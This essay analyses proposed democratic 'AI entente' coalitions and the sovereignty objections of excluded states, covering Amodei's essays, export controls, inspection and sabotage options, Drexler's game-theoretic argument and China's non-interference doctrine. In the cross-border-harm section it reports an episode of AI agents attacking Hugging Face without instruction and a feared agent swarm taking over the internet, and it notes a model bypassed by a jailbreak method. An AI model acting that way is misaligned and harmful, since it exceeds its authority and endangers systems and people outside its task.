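# Sovereignty objections to AI coalitions from the states they exclude

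## What an AI entente is and what it might do beyond its members

An AI entente is a coalition of democracies that seeks a lead in advanced AI, shares it among its members and restricts adversaries' access to it. "Entente" is French for "understanding" and is best known in English from the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, use the word for this strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the idea, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

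No treaty or organisation is called an AI entente. There is only a set of US export controls, a handful of essays and policy papers, and Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals that began in December 2025. Much of what the proposed coalition would do to make AI safer would affect outsiders, meaning states that are not members. A stabilization measure is any coalition action that affects outsiders and is meant to prevent dangerous AI development or use. Outsiders may regard such a measure as an attack on their right to govern themselves.

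The coalition would be able to withhold the specialised chips, usually called "compute", that advanced AI depends on. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-Chinese competition, credits the democracies' lead in compute partly to companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines for making them. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for all other countries combined.

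### The proposal in Amodei's essays

Amodei's first version appeared in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace. He suggested that democracies secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, quotes the central passage. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)". It would also offer a share of powerful AI's benefits (the "carrot") to more and more countries, on condition that they support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other states. He expected the worst adversaries to grow isolated until they, too,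 preferred the bargain to further competition.

The Journal of Political Risk article also highlights the step after the bargain, in which democracies would use the same technology to defeat censorship in autocracies and so help to democratize them. A government with no wish to compete in AI could still object to this part of the plan, because it concerns how outsiders govern themselves.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed a fuller programme in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for a global coalition that builds AI according to its members' common values. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. He wants the United States to expand and tighten its export controls and coordinate them with like-minded states, and he describes two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step. Members would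 also defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI, which would require enough cyberdefenses, drones and classified computing capacity. They would share intelligence collected with AI's help.

The rest of the programme looks more like ordinary economic diplomacy. Members would adopt compatible safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits faster among themselves and coordinate their response to job losses. Common approval procedures for medicines, for example, could speed up the testing of new drugs, and Amodei thinks such cooperation could help bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards against it in their own law.

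The coalition would grow gradually, starting with ideologically aligned democracies and then admitting countries that are "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Ideally the whole world would join. In the meantime, membership should become more attractive and staying outside less so, and the coalition would be in a strong position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. Amodei addresses sovereignty in one sentence, writing that the coalition would rest on coordination among sovereign states, each with full authority over its own affairs. He offers no equivalent assurance to states that decline to join, and even for members it is in tension with an entry condition about domestic repression.

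Early readers largely agreed on the shape of the plan. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described democracies "walling themselves off from autocracies" through supply chains and export controls. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* called it a governance model built around a closed group of states, with universal participation as a longer-term aspiration. This fairly describes the sequence, though a coalition that recruits from the start is less closed than one with a fixed membership.

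By September 2026, Amodei's main worry had become the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI has begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

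Amodei ties the third step back to the entente by saying that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He would therefore keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and act against smuggling and Chinese use of overseas data centres by remote access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would also try to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue similarly in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that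 a longer US lead gives more time to manage risks and adds leverage in international talks.

The two sides would negotiate over four levels of restriction. The lowest is a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, followed by mandatory testing of powerful models before release, a mutually agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely. He models the speed limit on SALT, the Soviet-American arms limitation talks of the Cold War. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. If that is right, the speed limit has a consequence for sovereignty, because any state that wants to enforce it will have to send inspectors into the other side's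 data centres or rely on spies.

A sequel at the end of November added little on this subject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomes a new US-Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the essay rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is likely necessary.

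### Rivals, hedgers and bystanders

One kind of outsider is the rival, which competes with the coalition for the lead in AI and is the intended target of its restrictions. In practice the rival is China, which Anthropic describes as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Anthropic hopes the United States and its allies can lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

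A hedger keeps ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Brazil has obvious reasons to hedge, since its largest trading partner is China and its second largest is the United States. Hedgers matter to both camps as customers. Anthropic lists "global distribution", meaning whose AI the world economy runs on, among the four fronts of the competition. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by selling cheap, subsidized ones abroad.

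Bystanders take no part in the rivalry, and mostly lack the means to, but it affects which chips they can buy, which models their hospitals and ministries can use, and whose safety rules come with them. The Korea Times describes "middle powers" that hope to influence the standards they will live under but cannot get enough chips to build their own frontier models. These states fall somewhere between hedgers and bystanders. A state can also change category without meaning to. In June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark praised a committee of the US House of Representatives for its work against the smuggling of chips to China through third countries. Closing loopholes in enforcement, the remedy Clark (2025) has in mind, would affect traders and customs officers in countries that may have no AI policy of their own.

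### Sovereignty, non-intervention and non-interference

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and people. The United Nations Charter adds sovereign equality, the rule that every state has the same legal standing, whatever its power. Owning most of the world's AI chips therefore gives a coalition no legal authority over anyone else. Non-intervention is the rule of international law against coercing another state in matters it may decide freely, such as its political system, economy and foreign policy. The International Court of Justice set out the test in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over American support for armed rebels. Under that test, an intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion, meaning pressure that takes away a state's free choice. Much hostile conduct falls short of coercion, and lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful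 act, such as refusing to trade where no treaty requires trade, retorsion. Non-interference is a broader political principle, central to Chinese diplomacy, that states stay out of each other's internal affairs. A government can invoke it against foreign criticism or against help for its dissidents, which a court would be unlikely to treat as coercion.

### Six kinds of stabilization measure

The mildest thing a coalition can do is strengthen defences at home or offer them abroad. This is already happening. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners under the name Project Glasswing. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic reports that, with access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits, including users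 in China. But an American company chose the partners, and governments that were not among them got the fixes without access to the model.

The next measure is refusing to sell chips, equipment or models. This too is in use, and is the coalition's main instrument so far. Three successive US administrations have restricted sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls in large part to "compute governance", the idea that whoever controls computing power can control the development of AI. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, since Chinese laboratories compete with it. It also concedes that those laboratories remain close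 behind, and attributes this to their talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. In law, a refusal to sell will usually count as retorsion unless a trade agreement forbids it.

A coalition may instead sell or share on conditions. The obvious condition is inspection, which for AI is still largely a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text that would postpone the development of AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. States would locate AI chips and place them under monitoring. The technology for such checks is immature, and Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on it so that parties that distrust each other can still make agreements. A state that negotiates a treaty and then admits inspectors is exercising its sovereignty, but one that agrees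 to admit them because it cannot otherwise buy chips may well feel that it had no choice. Conditions can also go beyond chips. The entry requirement on repression in Amodei's programme concerns how a government treats its own citizens.

Pressing third countries to align goes further, because it aims to change a state's dealings with others. For example, in December 2023 the head of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, said that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, after US officials voiced concern about its Chinese ties. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company four months later. States can also pressure the rival directly. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing agreement that would leave it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States be ready to threaten it with "throttling" to encourage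 a mutual deal.

Monitoring or cyber operations inside another state take place without that state's consent. States have long spied on foreign technology companies. In March 2014, for example, the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. It is not publicly known whether any government now does the same to foreign AI laboratories to check on dangerous work. The shared intelligence collection in Amodei's programme could include such operations, though he does not say so. An open coalition policy of carrying them out is hypothetical.

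The same is true of the most intrusive measure, disabling or destroying another state's AI systems. The nearest precedent, from a different field, is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Lifland, an advocate of pacing, favours a pause and a negotiated slowdown first. He would pursue "various strategies to slow down China", a phrase that could cover tighter export controls or sabotage, only if talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence. A coalition would not be the only party with a motive. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it could move against Taiwan, attack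 American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable.

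## The case for a coalition that acts without outsiders' consent

An entente that acted only with outsiders' consent could do little beyond strengthening its own defences. Its advocates therefore need to justify refusing, pressuring or restraining states that never agreed to its rules. Five reasons appear in their essays and policy papers or follow from older ideas about sovereignty. A good reason for withholding chips may be a poor one for demanding inspections and a worse one for sabotage.

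### No right to buy

The simplest argument for acting without outsiders' consent is that no state has a right to buy another's chips. A government that stops its own companies from exporting acts on its own territory, and the would-be buyer remains free to make chips, buy them elsewhere or do without. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compares selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. He thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years, so selling chips now would help China when the help matters most.

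A state can also join the coalition without losing its sovereignty. States give up some freedom of action whenever they sign a treaty, but the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in 1923 that the right to enter into international commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. On this reasoning, governments that agree on common export rules and safety tests are no less sovereign than the members of NATO.

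This covers only part of what the coalition would do. Amodei also hopes to influence other states' choices by making it less attractive to stay outside. Enforcement also extends beyond the first sale. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law covers chip sales but not remote access to the chips. To close that gap, Washington would have to influence which customers a data centre in a country such as Malaysia may serve.

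Advocates can reply that sellers often attach conditions to sensitive goods, and that a buyer who dislikes the conditions can decline to buy. This reply works well for unsold chips and less well for chips the buyer already owns. It also weakens as the coalition's share of supply grows, because buyers who refuse the conditions have fewer other suppliers.

### Harm that crosses borders

A more ambitious argument is that sovereignty does not entitle a state to endanger others. The usual authority is the Trail Smelter arbitration between Canada and the United States. A smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had released sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided that the case is of "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing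 evidence" establishes the injury. Lawyers now call this the no-harm rule, and later courts and treaties have extended it well beyond fumes.

Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat, applied a related idea to what governments do at home. In the 1990s, as the United Nations representative for people displaced within their own countries, he argued for "sovereignty as responsibility", the view that a government's claim to be free of outside interference depends on its protecting the people on its territory. He held that if a government cannot protect them, it should accept help, and if it refuses help while they suffer on a large scale, it should expect others to act.

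Applied to AI, these ideas would make a state answerable for dangerous systems that its companies build or release. Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official and a leading critic of the coalition, accepts that the danger crosses borders. Writing for the Toda Peace Institute in June 2026, he points out that a biological weapon designed with AI's help threatens people whichever bloc their governments align with. Anthropic offers some evidence of danger from China. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations. An American government testing centre found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Chinese laboratories also often release models that anyone can download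 and strip of any safeguards.

But the no-harm rule also applies to the coalition. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. This American incident helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress. He acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If he is right, other states have at least as good a complaint against the United States as against China.

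Trail Smelter is also an awkward precedent for unilateral action, because Canada had consented to the arbitration, the damage had already happened, and a tribunal, not the injured state, decided what the smelter must change. Governments put a similar limit on Deng's idea. The version that United Nations members endorsed in 2005, known as the responsibility to protect, leaves collective use of force to the Security Council, where China has a veto.

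The best answer to this is that a rule requiring proof of injury comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. The tribunal itself tried to prevent future harm by limiting the smelter's emissions and ordering the company to monitor them. This is a good argument that every state has a duty to take precautions with AI, but it doesn't settle who may enforce that duty. A self-appointed coalition has no more authority to enforce it than any other group of states.

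### An open door

An outsider can, in principle, join the coalition by meeting its standards. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail how a coalition might deal with those who remain outside. Zelikow is a historian and former American diplomat, and his co-authors include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jason Matheny of RAND. They are not entirely independent of Amodei, because Matheny and Cuéllar later commented on drafts of his June 2026 essay.

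They propose circles of cooperation. A small group, starting with Britain and the United States, would do the most secret work on AI threats and countermeasures. A wider group of countries that supply chips and equipment would coordinate on safety, and China would be welcome to join this group if it set up its own safety institute. The widest circle would consist of scientific panels and technical dialogue, and would include countries with no part in the defence work. They also describe a modern Atoms for Peace, in which the leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe systems with states that accept safeguards and regulate AI at home. Export controls on key hardware might enforce the bargain. They call this idea worth considering but do not endorse it, and they note that the original program had both notable successes and failures.

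Ryan objects on grounds of legitimacy, because he thinks people who must comply with rules should have had some part in shaping them. He observes that the developing world appears in Amodei's essay only once, as a recipient of benefits the coalition might hand out. Yet many developing countries are among the most exposed to biological and cyber risks, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is poorly defended. He adds that exclusion particularly harms democracies, since their claim to write rules for others rests on letting others take part.

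Countries that join the European Union accept a large body of law that they did not write, and they then get a vote on new laws. The coalition could offer late joiners the same, which would answer much of Ryan's complaint, but Amodei does not say whether they would have an equal voice. Zelikow and colleagues warn that formalising a divide between "haves" and "have nots" would be premature and unwise.

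Joining would be harder for China. The entry condition on repression is one obstacle, and Amodei also raises the possibility, as a stronger version of his position, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. Meeting that stronger demand would require China to give up one-party rule, whereas it could meet a testing standard by changing a policy.

### The time that agreement takes

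Advocates also argue that universal agreement may come too late. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, his phrase for AI that outperforms experts across most fields. Treaties among rivals usually take longer than acts of Congress. Zelikow and colleagues call the record of universal, inclusive controls on dangerous technology "bad". The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first arms control agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, eighteen years after the first atomic bombs and only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. Zelikow and colleagues also find the experience with biological and chemical weapons discouraging. AI adds another difficulty because companies, rather than governments, control the technology. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial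 Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June 2026 of an AI arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing.

Ryan draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear age. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system were designed for rivals as well as friends, and he thinks AI needs equally broad institutions. A closed coalition will struggle to verify anything outside its territory, because verification requires access to the places where the risks are, including places the coalition does not trust. Ryan acknowledges that the best counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention, where talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work. He sees this as a reason to start designing inspections early.

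He proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly would open a dedicated process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risk would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Designers of verification would draw on decades of arms control experience to find methods that work between rivals with little trust.
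- A body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

History gives some support to both sides. The 2001 talks failed because the United States, a would-be leader of the coalition, rejected the draft and walked away, so it is partly responsible for the slowness that supposedly makes the coalition necessary. Rivals can also agree faster on narrow subjects. The Korea Times cites the November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, though this was a political statement without inspections. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty banned only the nuclear tests that other states could detect from a distance, those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left out underground tests. This suggests that states will be slow to agree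 on the AI activities that are hardest to detect.

The coalition could act while Ryan's first three steps get under way. His fourth is harder to reconcile with everyone's consent, because a body able to restrict dangerous systems would sometimes have to restrict a state that objects. If that state had helped write the rules, the body would have a better claim to restrict it than a coalition would.

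### Tegmark's objection about racing

A coalition that moves early to save time has to use that time well, and Tegmark thinks an entente would use it badly. In *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he argues that if the West races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), China is virtually certain to race too, and both will cut corners on safety. By AGI he means AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either builds AGI. His reason is that developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

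He wants governments to promote "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, under national safety standards like those for drugs or aircraft. AGI would wait until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees. Each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, so the plan could start without a coalition. But Tegmark does not defend outsiders' consent. He expects that once the United States and China had their standards in place, they would have an incentive to cooperate on "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into following. Brazil or Kenya might then face two enforcers instead of one. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, raises a milder form of the same worry, that decisions by the two leading powers could shape how everyone else governs AI.

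Amodei replies that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a "buffer" that they can use to build AI more carefully while staying ahead. Anthropic adds that a close race is more dangerous, since companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. By September 2026 Amodei had moved closer to Tegmark's view of the danger. He now believes an extra year or two of work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

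The New Indian Express objects that he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The result depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, which the preprint calls "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, that outcome ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply does not end it. On this account, evidence about accidents would restrain China more than export controls would. A model with two players and four parameters is only suggestive, though, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

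Bauschard questions a premise that Amodei and his critics often share, that a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination. He notes that manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter as well. If the premise is wrong, there is less reason to hold a lead at outsiders' expense or to race desperately. A reader's comment under Tegmark's essay gets closer to the underlying disagreement, which is whether humanity has more to fear from losing control of AI or from permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who mainly fears losing control will give up much of the lead for a pause that someone who mainly fears authoritarian rule would reject.

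### Repression behind the border

The last of the five reasons follows from that second fear. Sovereignty protects whoever governs, and an autocrat may claim it in his people's name while using it to shield his repression of them. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Communist Party and have "no voice in the actions of their government". Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, a region in western China where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

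If AI could make a government impossible to remove, respecting that government's sovereignty would help it permanently deprive its people of their own. Amodei thinks that some cases of mass surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI should count as crimes against humanity, which governments cannot excuse as a domestic matter. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which gives states that worry about foreign interference clear grounds for their concern.

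Current Affairs, an American magazine, finds this view of the world shockingly simplistic, with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. It says the word "entente" recalls the alliances before 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), makes a more practical objection. Its writer, a freelance policy adviser, argues that Amodei needs China to negotiate and is unlikely to persuade it to do so by calling it a "grave danger".

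Amodei's account of the danger is less one-sided than these critics suggest. He ranks democracies second, after China, among the actors who might abuse AI to seize power, lists AI companies too, and notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would prohibit democratic governments from conducting domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. But those prohibitions would depend on members' own laws and on an international taboo that does not yet exist, so an outside state that accepts his warning about democracies has no way to make them comply.

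The argument also justifies some measures much better than others. Withholding chips may limit future automated repression, but it does little for someone already living under surveillance in Xinjiang, because the cameras there do not depend on frontier AI.

### Drexler's coercive cooperation

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, offers a different kind of justification in *Coercive Cooperation*. He proposes pressing a rival toward an outcome that would be better for the rival as well. His starting point is a choice facing two great powers, A and B. Each can cooperate, which means seeking defences that leave both secure, or seek domination through offensive superiority. He assigns rough payoffs to the results, shown here with A's first:

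| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler expects advanced AI to make both sides so rich that seizing the other's share would add little, so victory is worth only slightly more than cooperation. Defeat is a catastrophe, and when both sides seek domination, neither knows whether it will win or lose.

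Drexler writes that informed, rational states with "mutual confidence" would cooperate. The confidence is essential because two sides, A and B, that choose once and cannot check on each other will both race. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A still does better by racing, because a gamble is better than certain defeat. The same reasoning applies to B, so the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma.

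Verification changes the calculation if B would detect any cheating early enough to respond, because A can then choose only between cooperation and an open race. If A wins the race with probability *p* and otherwise loses, the race is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. That exceeds the 95 from cooperation only if *p* is above 0.975. A would have to be almost certain of victory to prefer the race, and A and B cannot both be right to be that confident.

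Drexler believes that states race anyway because they consider the cooperative outcome infeasible. They doubt that any technology could make both sides secure at once, and neither side will choose defeat. He argues that AI could design and produce defensive weapons on a huge scale, along with inspection systems that reassure a rival without exposing legitimate secrets. This would meet the conditions that the political scientist Robert Jervis set out for escaping the security dilemma. It is also the most speculative part of the argument. Nobody has built such defences, and Drexler relies on what he calls a truism, that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". He admits that intervention on that scale suggests dystopian prospects.

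Cooperation could fail even when it is feasible. B's leaders may not realise it is possible, their armed forces may be organised around winning, or they may fear that A will exploit any concession. A therefore applies pressure to overcome these obstacles. Much of the pressure comes from the dangers of the race itself, and the rest from ordinary diplomatic leverage. Drexler advises against open confrontation because some officials on B's side will probably already favour cooperation.

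He also prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. When A makes a threat, it commits to punishing B even though doing so would also harm A, so B may not believe it. When A gives a warning, it tells B what it would have reason to do anyway. "If you attack our homeland, we will defend ourselves" is a warning, while a promise to answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike is a threat. In an arms race, A can warn that continued competition puts both countries at risk of destruction, without promising to punish anyone. If B understands that mutual security is possible and still refuses, A may take the refusal as a sign of hostile intent and arm itself further.

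An export control works like a warning if coalition members would keep it in any case because they fear what China would do with the chips. It is closer to a threat if they impose it to get China to sign and would lift it once China did. Salib's proposal to threaten China with throttling is also closer to a threat.

### Who decides what benefits the pressured state

In Drexler's account, A fills in B's payoffs. Drexler concedes in a footnote that his numbers rest on material welfare and may undervalue goals such as "reclaiming sacred national soil". A government that cares about territory, status or its own hold on power might rank the four cells of the payoff matrix differently.

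The argument holds even if A's estimate of the benefit to B is fairly far off. If B has an even chance of winning, the race is worth zero to it, so it should prefer any settlement that it values above zero, even one worth far less than 95. The argument fails if B regards the settlement itself as a loss, which could happen if the terms fixed B permanently in second place or required political changes that its rulers thought would bring them down. Beijing might see Amodei's condition on repression as requiring such changes. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in cutting-edge technology. That may be propaganda, but it shows how far A's estimate of the benefit can be from the one B states in public.

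Drexler suggests that, as a safeguard, B should be welcome to put similar pressure on A. The coalition could test itself by asking whether it would accept the inspections and limits it wants China to accept. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators in American laboratories would partly meet this test, although he does not propose that China choose any of them.

Amodei's plan also fits Drexler's scheme badly because he wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily and negotiate from that position. Drexler warns that under deep uncertainty about AI, peace through strength cannot be distinguished in practice from pursuing offensive superiority. In Drexler's matrix, then, the coalition would be seeking domination while promising to cooperate later, and B would have to decide whether to believe the promise. A settlement between A and B would also decide much of what hedgers and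 bystanders could buy, build and run, but the matrix has no payoffs for them.

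## China's doctrine of non-interference applied to AI

China's government has long held that each state's own government decides what benefits that state. It traces this position to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India put in the preamble to a 1954 agreement about trade with Tibet. The two governments promised to respect each other's sovereignty and territory, refrain from aggression, stay out of each other's internal affairs, deal with each other as equals for mutual benefit, and coexist peacefully. Chinese diplomats still cite the principles and in recent years have applied the same ideas to chips, models and data.

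### The interests behind the Five Principles

In 1954 the People's Republic was five years old and badly isolated. The United States banned American trade with the mainland and recognised the rival government in Taiwan, which held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. Since 1952 a committee of Western governments and Japan had coordinated export controls that were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders had therefore experienced something rather like an entente long before anyone proposed one for AI.

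The Five Principles helped China in several ways. By signing the agreement, India accepted that Tibet was a region of China. Neighbours such as Burma and Indonesia worried that Beijing would stir up local communists or ethnic Chinese minorities, and the promise of non-interference partly reassured them. It also appealed to newly independent states because it made them the formal equals of their former rulers. Twenty-nine Asian and African governments meeting at Bandung, Indonesia, in 1955 adopted a longer list of principles that included most of the same ideas.

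China did not consistently keep its promise of non-interference. In the 1960s it armed communist rebels in Burma and supported others elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It fought India over their border in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. After the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government used the principle mainly to reject foreign criticism, as it has since done over Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

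The doctrine became harder to follow as Chinese companies and workers moved abroad. In 2011, China had to evacuate more than 35,000 of its citizens from the civil war in Libya. That year Wang Yizhou, a scholar of international relations at Peking University, published a book proposing "creative involvement". He thought China should help settle conflicts abroad through mediation, aid and peacekeeping, preferably with the consent of the governments concerned and the authority of the United Nations. China had already done something similar in 2007, when it helped persuade Sudan to admit a joint United Nations and African Union force to Darfur.

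Wang presented his idea as an addition to non-interference, and the government has kept the older term. But his version leaves more room for international oversight of AI. If consent or United Nations authority can make outside involvement legitimate, China could admit inspectors under a treaty it had signed without abandoning its doctrine. Inspectors from a coalition it had not joined would lack both.

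### From a right to develop AI to a right to choose it

In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang traces China's sovereignty argument about AI to a paper on AI ethics that its foreign ministry submitted in Geneva in November 2022, a month after Washington imposed broad controls on advanced chips. Most of the ministry's paper could have come from an American organisation, but it also called for regulation suited to "national conditions" and condemned the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, complained to the Security Council that a certain developed country was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony.

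Xi Jinping, China's president, turned these complaints into a general position in October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

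The words "social system" protect one-party rule, so they conflict directly with Amodei's condition that coalition members reject AI-powered repression. Under the Initiative, anyone who supplies AI abroad should also respect the customer country's sovereignty and obey its laws, which in China include censorship. Amodei's earlier proposal that democracies use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies is therefore nearly a textbook case of what Beijing means by interference.

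An equal right to develop AI is harder to interpret. On a modest reading, no state may forcibly stop another from building AI, which follows easily from sovereign equality. On a more ambitious reading, states that make advanced chips must not withhold them for political reasons. The Five Principles give this reading little support, because a state that refuses to sell chips does not enter another state's territory or run its affairs. To defend it, Beijing has to rely on the Principles' promise of "equality and mutual benefit".

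In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese deputy foreign minister, told the United Nations that AI was connected to the Global Governance Initiative, a broader programme Xi had announced earlier that month (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). He listed five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. He said every country should take part in decisions about AI on an equal footing, and governance should not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". He also urged states to resist overly broad uses of the concept of national security, the usual American justification for export controls.

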